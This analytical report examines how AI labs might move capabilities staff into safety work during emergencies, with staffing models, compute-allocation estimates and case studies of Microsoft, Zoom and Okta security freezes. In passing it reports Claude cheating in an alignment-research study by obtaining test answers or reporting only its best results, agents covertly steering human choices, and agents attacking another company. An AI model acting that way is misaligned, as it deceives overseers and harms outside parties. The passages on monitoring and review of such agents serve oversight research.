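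Part of that money buys safety work the lab would want anyway. Managers would feel the delay to the next model more than the expense. Taking up mentors' time could do more harm than the figure reflects, because a lab has few experienced safety researchers. Some of the 160 would have left the company by the time it needed them.

### What the labs have now

None of the three big labs appears to have published a standing program for temporarily lending capabilities researchers to safety teams. Anthropic rotated researchers out of pretraining and RL in the spring in response to an urgent problem, but it has not described a permanent version. Its nearest equivalents are the alignment training and RL teams' joint work on training environments and the interpretability team's project with Pretraining. Both let researchers get to know colleagues on the other team, but Anthropic hasn't said how many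 people take part.

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship that invites outside researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the lab, according to TNW. Like Anthropic's fellowship, it brings in newcomers rather than training the company's own capabilities staff.

Google DeepMind has had an artificial general intelligence safety team for many years. Its head, Rohin Shah, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the team now needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who would look for the ideal method and write a paper. Gemini is a single set of model weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from languages to speed, and a change meant to improve safety can damage any of the others. Filters outside the model are much easier to change quickly.

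If Shah is right, the rotation should run in both directions. Engineers who ship changes to Gemini know which changes break things, and safety researchers could learn that by spending three months with them. The project each newcomer finishes should be a change that reaches the real model, because even a good prototype would teach them little about the slowest part of the job.

### Google's loan of developers to its reliability engineers

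Google's Mission Control programme is a closer precedent from outside AI safety. It let engineers who worked on products spend six months as site reliability engineers (SREs), the software engineers who keep large services running. Google wanted more engineers to understand how to build and operate a very reliable service (Newson 2016, *Adventures in SRE-land*). It had about 2,000 SREs by 2016, up from seven in 2003.

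Google developers could rotate into a site reliability engineering (SRE) team with their manager's permission and could go on call, a Google engineer said in an interview published by Container Solutions, a software consultancy. Paul Newson joined the Seattle team that looks after Google Compute Engine, which rents computing power to customers. He was then a developer advocate, who helped outside programmers use Google's products, he said in GCP Podcast's *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson*. After his rotation he became an "SRE Advocate" and taught customers about reliability, according to GCP Podcast's *SRE II with Paul Newson*.

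The only result Google gave is that about half of the people who finished a rotation chose to stay SREs. That suggests six months was long enough for people to do the job and like it. But they had volunteered, so a lab that assigned people to rotations would probably keep fewer. Google doesn't seem to have published data on whether services became more reliable, or whether people who returned to product work were faster to help in later outages.

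If half of the rotated staff stayed in safety, a lab on the schedule above would add 40 permanent safety staff a year, which is a larger gain than a reserve. But capabilities managers would lose a tenth of their staff every year, and if the programme needed their permission, as Mission Control did, many would start refusing it.

Security-champion schemes are less disruptive than rotation because nobody changes teams. A security champion is a developer who pays special attention to security in their own team's software and keeps in touch with the security specialists. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) recommends champions based on practitioners' webinars. It also reports the practitioners' view that mixing security people into development teams helps when developers won't take responsibility for security or nobody is sure who is responsible. These are informed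 opinions, and the study doesn't compare teams with and without champions. A lab could appoint a safety champion in each RL team, who would at least know whom to call. Champions get less practice at safety work than staff who rotate, so they would be better at passing on an alarm than at joining the response.

### Why a chain of skills is enough

A lab doesn't have to train everyone for every job. The best evidence for this comes from car factories. In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, Jordan and Graves (1991; journal version 1995) asked how many models each plant should be able to build when nobody can predict which will sell.

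Jordan and Graves's smallest example has two plants that can each build 100 cars. Demand for each of two models is 50, 100 or 150, with equal chances. If each plant builds a different model, it sells 50, 100 or 100 cars, an average of 83.3, so the two plants average 167 together. If both can build either model, they lose sales only when total demand exceeds 200, and average sales rise to 178. To reach 178 without flexibility, each plant would need capacity for almost 17 more cars by exact calculation, though Jordan and Graves give about 15.

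The same arithmetic applies to people. If each of four ten-person teams needs 5, 10 or 15 people's work in a given week, with equal chances and independently of the others, the four teams together need 40 people's work on average. Working through all 81 combinations gives these results.

| Who can do what | Times someone has to learn a new job | Average work done |
|---|---|---|
| Every team does only its own job | 0 | 33.3 |
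| Teams 1 and 2 learn each other's jobs, as do 3 and 4 | 40 | 35.6 |
| Team 1 learns job 2, team 2 learns job 3, team 3 learns job 4 | 30 | 35.5 |
| The same, and team 4 learns job 1 | 40 | 36.8 |
| Everyone learns every job | 120 | 36.8 |

The fourth arrangement, a closed chain, does as well as training everyone for everything, with a third of the training, because a shortage in one team can pass along the chain until it reaches a team with people to spare. The pairs take as much training as the chain, but a shortage in one pair can't pass to the other.

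The match is exact only because staffing needs in this example vary only moderately. If two neighbouring teams needed 20 people each and the other two needed none, the chain could supply only 30 of the 40 people needed.

Jordan and Graves got similar results in a simulation of ten plants and ten models, with demand for each model averaging 100 and varying widely. Sales were 853 with no flexibility and 954 with total flexibility, and direct calculation comes within three units of these two figures. With a closed chain, in which each plant builds two models and the links form a single loop, sales were 950, or 96 percent of the possible gain. Five separate pairs achieved 43 percent of the gain, and a chain missing its last link achieved 75 percent. In a case based on real vehicles, with 16 models and 8 plants, adding six well-chosen links gave 94 percent of the benefit of total flexibility,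 which would have needed 110 added links.

The chain also lets each plant add a product similar to one it already makes. One plant could make trucks and vans, and the next vans and cars, so no plant would have to make both trucks and cars. A lab could link related jobs in the same way. Engineers who keep training runs going could learn monitoring, monitoring staff could learn security, security staff could learn to repair the sandboxes and code of RL environments, and RL environment engineers could learn to look after training runs.

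Suppose that in an emergency, monitoring and security come to need 15 people each, while managers cut training runs and environment building to 5 each. All ten training-run engineers move to monitoring, which frees five monitoring staff to join security. Five RL engineers keep building environments and five take over the training runs. The lab covers every job, even though no RL engineer has worked on monitoring.

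This works because the managers cut the capabilities work. When needs rise and fall together, flexibility gains much less. Jordan and Graves give a formula for average output when capacity equals average demand:

output = mμ − 0.399σ√(m²ρ + Km(1 − ρ))

Here m is the number of jobs, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the demand for each, K is the number of separate chains, and ρ is the correlation between any two demands. With ten jobs, an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, joining ten teams into one chain raises output from 880 to 962 if demands are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, output rises only to 911, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't rise at all. A chain of only safety teams would therefore help little in a crisis that overloaded all of them. The chain has to include capabilities teams, because an order can reduce their work.

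The model also leaves out some differences between people and plants. A plant with the right tools builds its second product about as well as its first, but a reassigned engineer starts slowly, and her skills fade without practice. The chain is still a good guide to which jobs to pair, but its percentages are too optimistic for staff.

### Safety inside research or apart from it

A safety team's place in the company's structure affects how easily staff can rotate through it. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mia Glaese, who now runs the safety teams, was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*.

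The merger also left a separate line of safety managers in place. OpenAI's research leads for the various dangerous capabilities all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to TNW.

Embedding safety staff among the people who build models helps each group learn the other's skills, and it would make rotating between the two roles a small change. TNW adds that a central risk team's warnings can be ignored because its members aren't the people closest to the models. Shah's account of Gemini also supports embedding, since a separate safety team has to persuade busy engineers that each change won't harm anything else they care about. OpenAI made a similar move in 2024, when it folded its superalignment researchers into the wider research arm, and Holmes saw some merit in this in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

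Keeping safety work in a separate team protects researchers' ability to object, because a safety researcher whose manager is also responsible for the next launch has a reason to keep quiet. TNW argues that when the work is divided by subject, no single team sees the whole risk, and outsiders can't identify one team that was responsible for a decision. But a company can also disband a separate team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team within a year.

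The slowdown of Astra in August, weeks after the merger, is some evidence that a merged organization can still delay a model. But by then OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, so the danger was plain to everyone. A case where only the safety staff could see the problem would be a harder test.

A rotation depends on who leads the safety teams as much as on how the teams are organized. By mid-August, Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had all left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). An engineer who had rotated through safety the year before might have found that few of the leaders she knew were still there.

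A lab could embed the people who build monitors and repair environments, and keep a smaller group with its own budget to judge whether a model is safe. Rotating staff should join the builders, because if they helped judge launches, they might have to delay one run by a manager they would soon work for again.

Google does a version of this with its site reliability engineers (SREs). They work closely with product teams, and Google's *SRE Team Lifecycles* suggests placing a new SRE inside a product or operations team when a problem needs hands-on work. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, Google protects SREs' time by capping routine operations at 50 percent of their work. Any excess goes back to the product developers, who take over bugs and join the on-call rota until the load falls.

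A lab could apply the same rule to monitoring. At Anthropic, for example, staff read only a tiny share of the records that monitors flag. Under a cap, the teams whose agents produced the unread records would have to read some of them, and their engineers would learn to judge alerts as part of their normal work. The safety team would still have to recheck a sample, because those engineers would be judging their own agents.

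## How many people to move, and what they add

In an emergency, a lab's experienced safety staff have to teach the people who arrive to help, which takes time away from handling the problem. A large move can therefore reduce the amount of safety work a lab does in the first weeks. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, similarly wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. A simple model, using only illustrative numbers, can estimate how long the slowdown lasts.

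### A model of the first weeks

Say a lab has S safety experts and sends them N newcomers. Each newcomer spends T weeks learning the work, which takes up a fraction m of one expert's time. Over those weeks her output rises evenly from zero to a fraction e of an expert's, and it stays there until the emergency ends.

The experts can't spend more than all their time teaching, so the largest possible intake is

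N = S/m

With 100 experts and m = 0.25, the limit is 400 newcomers. With that many, the experts would do no safety work of their own until the ramp-up ended.

In an emergency of D weeks that ends before the ramp-up does, each newcomer produces eD²/2T expert-weeks of work and costs mD expert-weeks of teaching. These are equal when

D = 2mT/e

This formula gives the break-even length when 2m is at most e. When 2m is greater than e, newcomers' work has not made up for the time spent teaching them by the end of the ramp-up, and the break-even length is T/2 + mT/e. In an emergency longer than the ramp-up, the total gain is N × [e(D − T/2) − mT].

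If 300 newcomers join the 100 experts, with m = 0.25, an eight-week ramp-up and e = 0.6, the break-even length is about 6.7 weeks.

| Weeks since the move | Experts' own weekly output | Newcomers' weekly output | Total | Gain or loss so far, in expert-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 70 | −105 |
| 4 | 25 | 90 | 115 | −120 |
| 6 | 25 | 135 | 160 | −45 |
| 8 | 100 | 180 | 280 | +120 |
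| 12 | 100 | 180 | 280 | +840 |

The experts alone would have done 1,200 expert-weeks of work in 12 weeks, so the move adds 70 percent. In four weeks they would have done 400, and the move reduces that to 280.

Managers rarely know how long an emergency will last. If it would last either four weeks or 12, the move would be worth making on average if the chance of 12 weeks were above one in eight, because the move gains seven times as much in the long emergency as it loses in the short one. But this assumes that work done in week one is worth as much as work done in week ten. If a model has just escaped and is attacking other companies' computers, a lab may care far more about the first few days, when the team's output falls by three quarters.

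A lab could reduce that early loss by sending the newcomers in two groups. If 150 people arrived at once and 150 more arrived four weeks later, the experts would keep 62.5 percent of their time for the emergency in the first month instead of 25 percent. But the total gain over 12 weeks would be smaller, 480 expert-weeks instead of 840.

### The number matters less than the job

The break-even length depends heavily on the kind of work, but not on the number of people moved (N). Engineers securing a familiar kind of system might need little teaching (m = 0.1) and level off at 90 percent of an expert's output after a two-week ramp-up. An engineer reassigned to an unfamiliar research problem might need half a year to reach 30 percent.

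| | Familiar infrastructure work | The middle case above | Unfamiliar research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching share, m | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ramp-up, T | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Final output, e | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Most newcomers 100 experts can take | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Break-even length | Under half a week | 6.7 weeks | About 35 weeks |
| Gain per newcomer in 4 weeks | +2.5 expert-weeks | −0.4 | −0.9 |
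| Gain per newcomer in 12 weeks | +9.7 expert-weeks | +2.8 | −2.2 |

If the lab sent 200 of its 300 newcomers to infrastructure work and 100 to the middle job, it would gain 2,220 expert-weeks in 12 weeks, more than two and a half times the gain from sending all 300 to the middle job. It would also need only 45 experts to teach at the start. A manager who can predict which people's skills are already close to what the new work requires therefore gains more than one who gets permission to move more people.

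In the same table's middle case, moving 300 people for 12 weeks takes 3,600 weeks away from capabilities work and adds 840 expert-weeks of safety work, or more than four weeks lost for each expert-week gained. For infrastructure work, the ratio is about 1.2 to one.

Training people in advance mostly shortens T. If former rotators needed a two-week refresher instead of an eight-week ramp-up, the break-even length in the middle case would fall from 6.7 weeks to 1.7, and the 12-week gain from moving 300 people would rise from 840 expert-weeks to 1,830.

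m, T and e are assumptions, and the evidence from 2026 constrains them only loosely. Most of Anthropic's product teams learned their security work and finished it within two or three months, so their ramp-up must have been much shorter. OpenAI's sprint closed 53 serious issues on its first day, which is consistent with a ramp-up of days for repair work, although experienced security staff may have closed most of them. Neither case provides a figure for research. A lab could easily collect its own figures from any rotation by recording the week in which each person's work first passed review unchanged and the hours mentors spent on them.

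The model also leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs who might need to talk, and among 400 there are 79,800. A lab can avoid most of those conversations when the work divides into separate pieces, such as one service per engineer, but not when everybody is trying to work out why an AI model lied. So for research, the true gain is probably smaller than the model predicts, and the best number of people to move may be well below S/m.

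### What extra compute adds

The model assumes that newcomers have the chips they need. Security engineers need few, but if 300 alignment researchers joined 100 others without extra compute, each would have a quarter as much as the original 100 had, and many would spend the emergency waiting for experiments to run.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much extra compute would help. The model covers the same 18-month period as his paper on allocating compute, and safety knowledge again lowers the danger from every later model. If s is the share of the lab's compute that goes to safety research, and 5 percent is the usual share, the speed of learning compared with usual is

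learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Half of the usual learning comes from studying the models a lab has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. If a lab put all its compute into safety, that share would be 20 times as large. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, so that half of the learning would be about 4.47 times as fast, and learning overall only about 2.74 times as fast.

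| Share of compute on safety | Speed of learning | Later danger removed in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.5 | 11 percent |
| 5 percent (usual) | 1 | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.21 | 25 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.5 | 30 percent |
| 55 percent (all research compute) | 2.16 | 40 percent |
| 100 percent | 2.74 | 48 percent |

The last column applies the model's fitted rate, at which a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. A 12-week emergency in which every capabilities researcher gave up their chips for safety work would remove 40 percent, about twice as much as the lab would have removed anyway. That is a substantial gain, but bringing the model's most dangerous system under the monthly risk limit in Gan's scenario would require halving the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the lab's compute.

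These numbers rest on several judgments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists both halves of the formula and the 5 percent share as assumptions in a related model. The 8.3 percent is based on estimates by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent under full-speed development and about 40 percent under a system of outside risk assessments and government limits. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk that much. He writes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

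The formula's shape matters as much as its fitted rate. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, 20 times the compute would give only 1.35 times the learning. If the half that responds to compute had no diminishing returns, the same increase would give 10.5 times. The formula also uses only the share of compute, so a lab that holds that share at 5 percent learns no faster even if its total compute doubles every six months. When Gan let learning grow with the amount as well, the chance of catastrophe at full speed fell from 75 to 59 percent.

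Gan's formula and the ramp-up model give different answers about large moves. In the ramp-up model's middle case, the team eventually does 2.8 times as much work as before. If its compute grew in proportion, from 5 percent of the total to 14 percent, learning would be only a third faster under Gan's formula. The ramp-up model is probably more accurate for work that divides into separate pieces, such as closing security holes, because the fiftieth hole may be as dangerous as the first. Gan's formula is probably more accurate for research, where a sensible team runs its most promising experiments first.

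Extra time also lowers risk much more than extra compute in these models. In Gan's model of racing labs, giving safety a quarter of every lab's compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. A rule shared by all the labs that stretches the same period from 18 months to 69 lowers it to 4 percent.

### Who should give up the compute

The extra chips have to come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. Taking chips from customers worsens their service immediately but leaves the schedule for new models unchanged. Taking them from research protects customers for now, but better models arrive later, and research finishes later and so frees its own chips later. Slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model arrives.

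Whether extra safety work should take resources from research, or only from serving customers, depends on how many of the chips freed by finishing research customers could use. If they could use all of them, delay loses a lot, and the resources should come from serving customers. If they could use none, delay loses little, and some resources should come from research too. In Gan's baseline, the dividing line is where a lab that has finished its research can use 63.5 percent of its compute to serve customers.

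Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 favor taking compute from research rather than from paying customers. Paying customers received at most 27 percent of compute spending, and when research already has a large share, losing a little of it causes little delay. But this result is fragile. In 2025 the customers' share was at most 38 percent, which slightly favored taking compute from customers instead. The accounts also group free users and internal use with research, so the true research share may be lower than it looks. The result also depends on the value placed on customer service, which is a judgment.

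When many researchers move, it is better to take the chips they need from research than from customers. Each additional chip taken from customers harms them more than the last, because they have fewer left. Once customers have lost about 30 percent of the service they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, taking any further chips from research does less harm, even if customers could eventually use every chip that research released. In an emergency there is also a practical reason to use research chips, since researchers who stop training a new model leave its chips idle. Halving the research share for the whole period would delay its end by about four months, which would use up some of the lab's lead.

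Gan's results also support putting the most compute into safety at the start. If the extra safety compute is taken from customers, the best schedule he found starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and lowers the share in steps, returning to 5 percent only after about 15 of the 18 months, when the models are halfway up the capability scale. This schedule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for a steady share that takes the same amount of compute from customers.

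### Directing and reviewing AI agents

AI agents change how many people need to move, because a reassigned researcher may never do the work herself. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In that part of the work, a newcomer directs and reviews agents from her first day.

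AI agents should shorten the ramp-up in some ways, because they can explain unfamiliar code and run tools that would take a person weeks to learn. But they also take over much of the work a newcomer could have done well, and leave her with the judgments she is least prepared to make. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86 percent of the time. Someone new to safety research would probably find it even harder to disagree with an agent that seems to know the field.

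Extra people would most obviously help with reviewing flagged records. If each newcomer at Anthropic could read 100 a week, which is a guess, 300 newcomers would read 30,000. That is 600 times the 50 or so that staff read now, but less than a third of the 100,000 that the monitors flag. The benefit would be less than 600-fold, because staff already read the records that automated filters rank as most worth their time. But the number of flags might rise quickly in a crisis. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags from a single incident would take years to clear at 50 a week, although they accept that a company would probably work faster in an emergency.

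Acting on an alert can take longer than getting someone to read it. In OpenAI's September DNS incident, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. More reviewers would hardly have shortened the delay, but one with the authority and confidence to stop the run might have.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing reviewers by planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewers miss. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues say no company has published such a test of the people who review its agents. A lab that tested newcomers every week would also learn how long they take to get up to speed, because it could see when their detection rate stopped improving.

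### Automated alignment researchers and 28 people

In a study from August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score each method closed. It rejected methods that made the model less capable, and a monitoring agent read every proposal before Claude ran it, partly to stop Claude from copying its own behaviour into the model.

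Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it worked with. Most of the methods were refinements of published ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals used the same known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

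Anthropic compared these results with proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, six experienced researchers proposed methods that closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while Claude closed an average of 85 percent across several runs. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. Claude could also learn from its mistakes, and made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic therefore regards the exercise "less as a direct comparison" and more as support for having Claude find promising methods and people refine them.

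The study doesn't measure what 28 researchers could do with a month and plenty of compute, which matters for deciding how many people to move. It does suggest that, on a problem with a good test, a lab gains little by asking many newcomers for ideas they never get to try. It also suggests that the lab would do better to let agents run the attempts and have a few experienced people check the results.

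Another part of the study is closer to a real emergency. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 approaches and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The best approach used just over 2,000 training examples. A lab that discovered a familiar kind of misbehaviour late in development could therefore have a partial fix within days, before most reassigned staff were up to speed. But Anthropic didn't test whether such improvements survive further RL training on other tasks, so the fix might not last.

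Checking the agents would still take people. Anthropic had already learned that Claude could cheat in such research, by obtaining the answers to tests or reporting only its best results. Another Claude model read about 1,600 records from the study and found cheating attempts in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the current model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning. If each engineer read 100 records a week, 16 reassigned engineers could read all 1,600 in a week, without relying on one Claude model to judge another.

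All ten failures had public tests, usually three to five each. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, and an emergency could easily begin with one of these. Agents couldn't then search for a fix by trial and error until somebody decided what to measure. The experts have to make that decision, so a lab that kept them busy teaching 300 newcomers would slow down its agents as well.

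## Stopping product work to fix security: Microsoft, Zoom, Okta and others

Software companies have several times stopped product work to fix security problems, and Microsoft did it with far more people than any AI lab has moved to safety work. Much like Anthropic's engineers in the spring of 2026, the engineers stayed at their company, worked on familiar systems and expected to return to their old jobs. The oldest of these efforts began more than 24 years ago, long enough to see what happened after the emergency ended.

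### Microsoft's Windows security push

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's server software. That December Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining such flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) that Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it. Craig Mundie, another executive, wanted the company to focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates adopted the idea and announced it as "Trustworthy Computing" in an email to all full-time employees on January 15, 2002.

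Gates told employees that security would now come before features. This was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) gave it a better chance of success than the others, partly because it came from the top executive. Gates praised a change to Outlook that blocked email viruses, but The Register replied that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation to make it.

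Microsoft then halted work on its next Windows server and on service packs (bundles of fixes) for Windows XP and Windows 2000. It planned for 7,000 programmers to stop development for February and take security training, according to a New York Times story cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. The halt lasted at least twice as long as planned. In a letter to customers a year later, Gates wrote that 8,500 Windows engineers had stopped development for ten weeks, and Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks.

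The training covered secure coding, testing and threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker could get at a program before looking for faults in its code. Howard's book already described the common mistakes. Steve Lipner, the director of security assurance, whom Stevenson interviewed for CODE Magazine about the push, had worked on security since 1970. A few experts could therefore teach thousands of engineers what the field already knew.

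After the training, the engineers examined the design, code and documentation of Windows, which took two months according to *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003). Gates wrote that threat analysis found half of all the bugs the engineers identified. Many of those would have taken longer to find by reading code line by line.

When Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, launched Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, he put the investment in Trustworthy Computing at $200 million, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003). If all of that went on the security push, it comes to about $2,350 a week for each of the 8,500 engineers, roughly what an engineer cost at the time. The figure therefore probably leaves out any sales Microsoft lost by delaying three releases.

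### Fewer flaws in the next release

At first the push seemed to have changed little. By mid-September 2002, Microsoft had issued 48 security bulletins, its public notices of flaws and fixes, and Thurrott expected the year's total to pass the record of 60 set in 2001. But many of those bulletins covered software that Microsoft had shipped before the push.

The new server was a better test. In 2005 Lipner and Howard compared the first year of each Windows server release. Microsoft had issued 62 critical or important bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of about 61 percent. Microsoft did the counting itself and had to apply its severity ratings to the older product retrospectively. Some of the improvement came from leaving features out of the standard installation, including the web server that Code Red had attacked. This protects customers as well as fixing bugs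 does, but engineers can do it without finding any.

The review missed some serious flaws. In July 2003 Microsoft patched a fault in networking code that Windows Server 2003 shared with older versions, and in August the Blaster worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. MCPmag had warned at the launch that Microsoft would have to keep patching at full pace for several years. Michael Stephenson, a product manager for the new server, admitted in an account Microsoft published, "We're not there yet."

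Microsoft turned its security push into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. Product groups had to produce threat models, review their code, let testers attack the product and pass a final security review. According to Microsoft, streamlining the procedure took many years.

### How Microsoft's attention lapsed

In September 2014, during a round of layoffs, Microsoft closed Trustworthy Computing as a separate group and moved its remaining staff into other divisions. The Security Development Lifecycle continued, but running the whole programme was no longer anyone's main job.

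In 2023 hackers with ties to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts that studied major hacks, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021 to keep the service running, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had not set up an automatic process instead.

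The board quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it. This doesn't mean the 2002 push failed. It taught engineers to look for dangers mainly in Windows code, while the 2023 attack exploited the way Microsoft ran its cloud services, a business that barely existed in 2002. A lab that secured its training clusters this year could find that work outdated much sooner, because its systems change faster.

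The board suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider giving security work priority over cloud features until security had substantially improved. Microsoft had already announced a programme called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. It expanded the programme in May 2024, when it also tied part of senior executives' pay to security. In *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft claimed to have devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to security. That is about 31,000 person-years, or 19 times as much work as 8,500 people could do in ten weeks. A press release from Microsoft (2026) raised the number of engineers to 35,000.

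A full-time "equivalent" adds up parts of many people's time, so it doesn't show how many engineers, if any, left product work. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the company's claim that its security initiative was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft hadn't halted development of its main platforms as it had in 2002. The initiative could be the largest by hours worked and still have interrupted less product work than the 2002 halt. Spreading security work across many people's time suits a programme that lasts for years, but it is less useful when a lab needs people within a week, because staff still have their old deadlines.

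Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's 18 objectives as having reached their target after more than two and a half years, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made "significant progress". The figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) mostly count protections. Phishing-resistant logins covered 99.97 percent of pairs of users and devices, and staff had removed 1.4 million unused apps. These protections are useful, but the figures don't measure how many attacks still succeed. In July 2025, well into the programme, attackers broke into customers' SharePoint document servers after Microsoft's first patch had failed to close the flaws completely.

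### Zoom's 90-day freeze

Zoom had 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020. The sudden growth exposed weak privacy and security. On April 1, 2020, its chief executive, Eric Yuan, froze work on all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security for 90 days and promised to move all the company's engineers to those problems, according to BetaNews. Zoom had about 2,800 employees, but it didn't publish how many engineers it moved.

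Zoom made seven commitments and reported on each on July 1. According to Zoom (2020), engineers released over 100 features during the freeze. CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards* lists stronger encryption, a button for reporting abusive users, and default passwords and waiting rooms for meetings among them. Zoom also bought Keybase, an encryption company, and began building end-to-end encryption, which would prevent even Zoom from listening to a call. Three outside firms tested its systems for weaknesses, and executives answered questions from the public in 13 weekly webinars.

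Yuan had also promised a report on government requests for user data. Sharma, in *Zoom misses its June 30 deadline to release transparency report*, noted that Zoom had reported "significant progress" without giving a new date. Zoom published the report on December 18, almost six months late. Engineers on a feature freeze can't do much to help with such a report, which depends on lawyers and old records.

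In November 2020 Zoom settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 the company had told customers their calls had end-to-end encryption when they didn't. The alleged conduct began years before the freeze, so the settlement isn't evidence that the freeze failed. The settlement required an independent assessment of Zoom's security every two years, which the freeze had not included.

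Stronger evidence about the freeze itself comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Silvanovich (2022) found a bug in Zoom's apps and video servers that let an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory. The servers also lacked address space layout randomization, a standard protection that loads a program at unpredictable memory addresses so that attackers can't easily find code to hijack. Zoom turned it on in November 2021, 17 months after the freeze ended. Silvanovich didn't manage to build a complete attack, but believed that someone with enough resources could, and could then listen to meetings that weren't end-to-end encrypted.

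Zoom's published scope for its outside tests included its data centre configuration, web application and client apps, but didn't mention the code inside its video servers. Managers had 90 days to show improvement, which gave them a reason to favour changes customers could see, such as waiting rooms, over fixing a missing memory protection that nobody outside the company could easily see.

### Okta's second attempt

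Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had already tried a security plan before it stopped product work, starting it in April 2022 and declaring it complete in October, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Less than a year later, an intruder got into its customer support system. Okta first estimated that the breach affected 1 percent of the system's customers, but in late November 2023 it admitted that the intruder had taken names and email addresses for all of them.

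Okta paused product development for 90 days in November. Its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, called the plan Program Bedrock and said no other project was more important. CRN's *Okta's 90-Day Delay On Product Releases Is A 'Critical' Step* reports that launches announced in October would come about 90 days late, except for Privileged Access, a product for controlling powerful accounts that went on general sale that week. The exception was sensible because the product was finished and delaying it would have freed hardly anyone.

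In late February 2024, after the 90 days had passed, more than 400 of Okta's 1,000 engineers were working on security full-time, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is a much larger share than Anthropic moved in 2026, though it isn't clear how many of the 400 were already doing security work before the breach. Okta now required administrators to prove their identity in more than one way, and it tied each administrator's session to the network where it began so that a stolen session couldn't be used elsewhere. It also promised to double its security investment over the next 12 months, according to Computer Weekly's *Okta doubles down on cyber in wake of high-profile breaches*.

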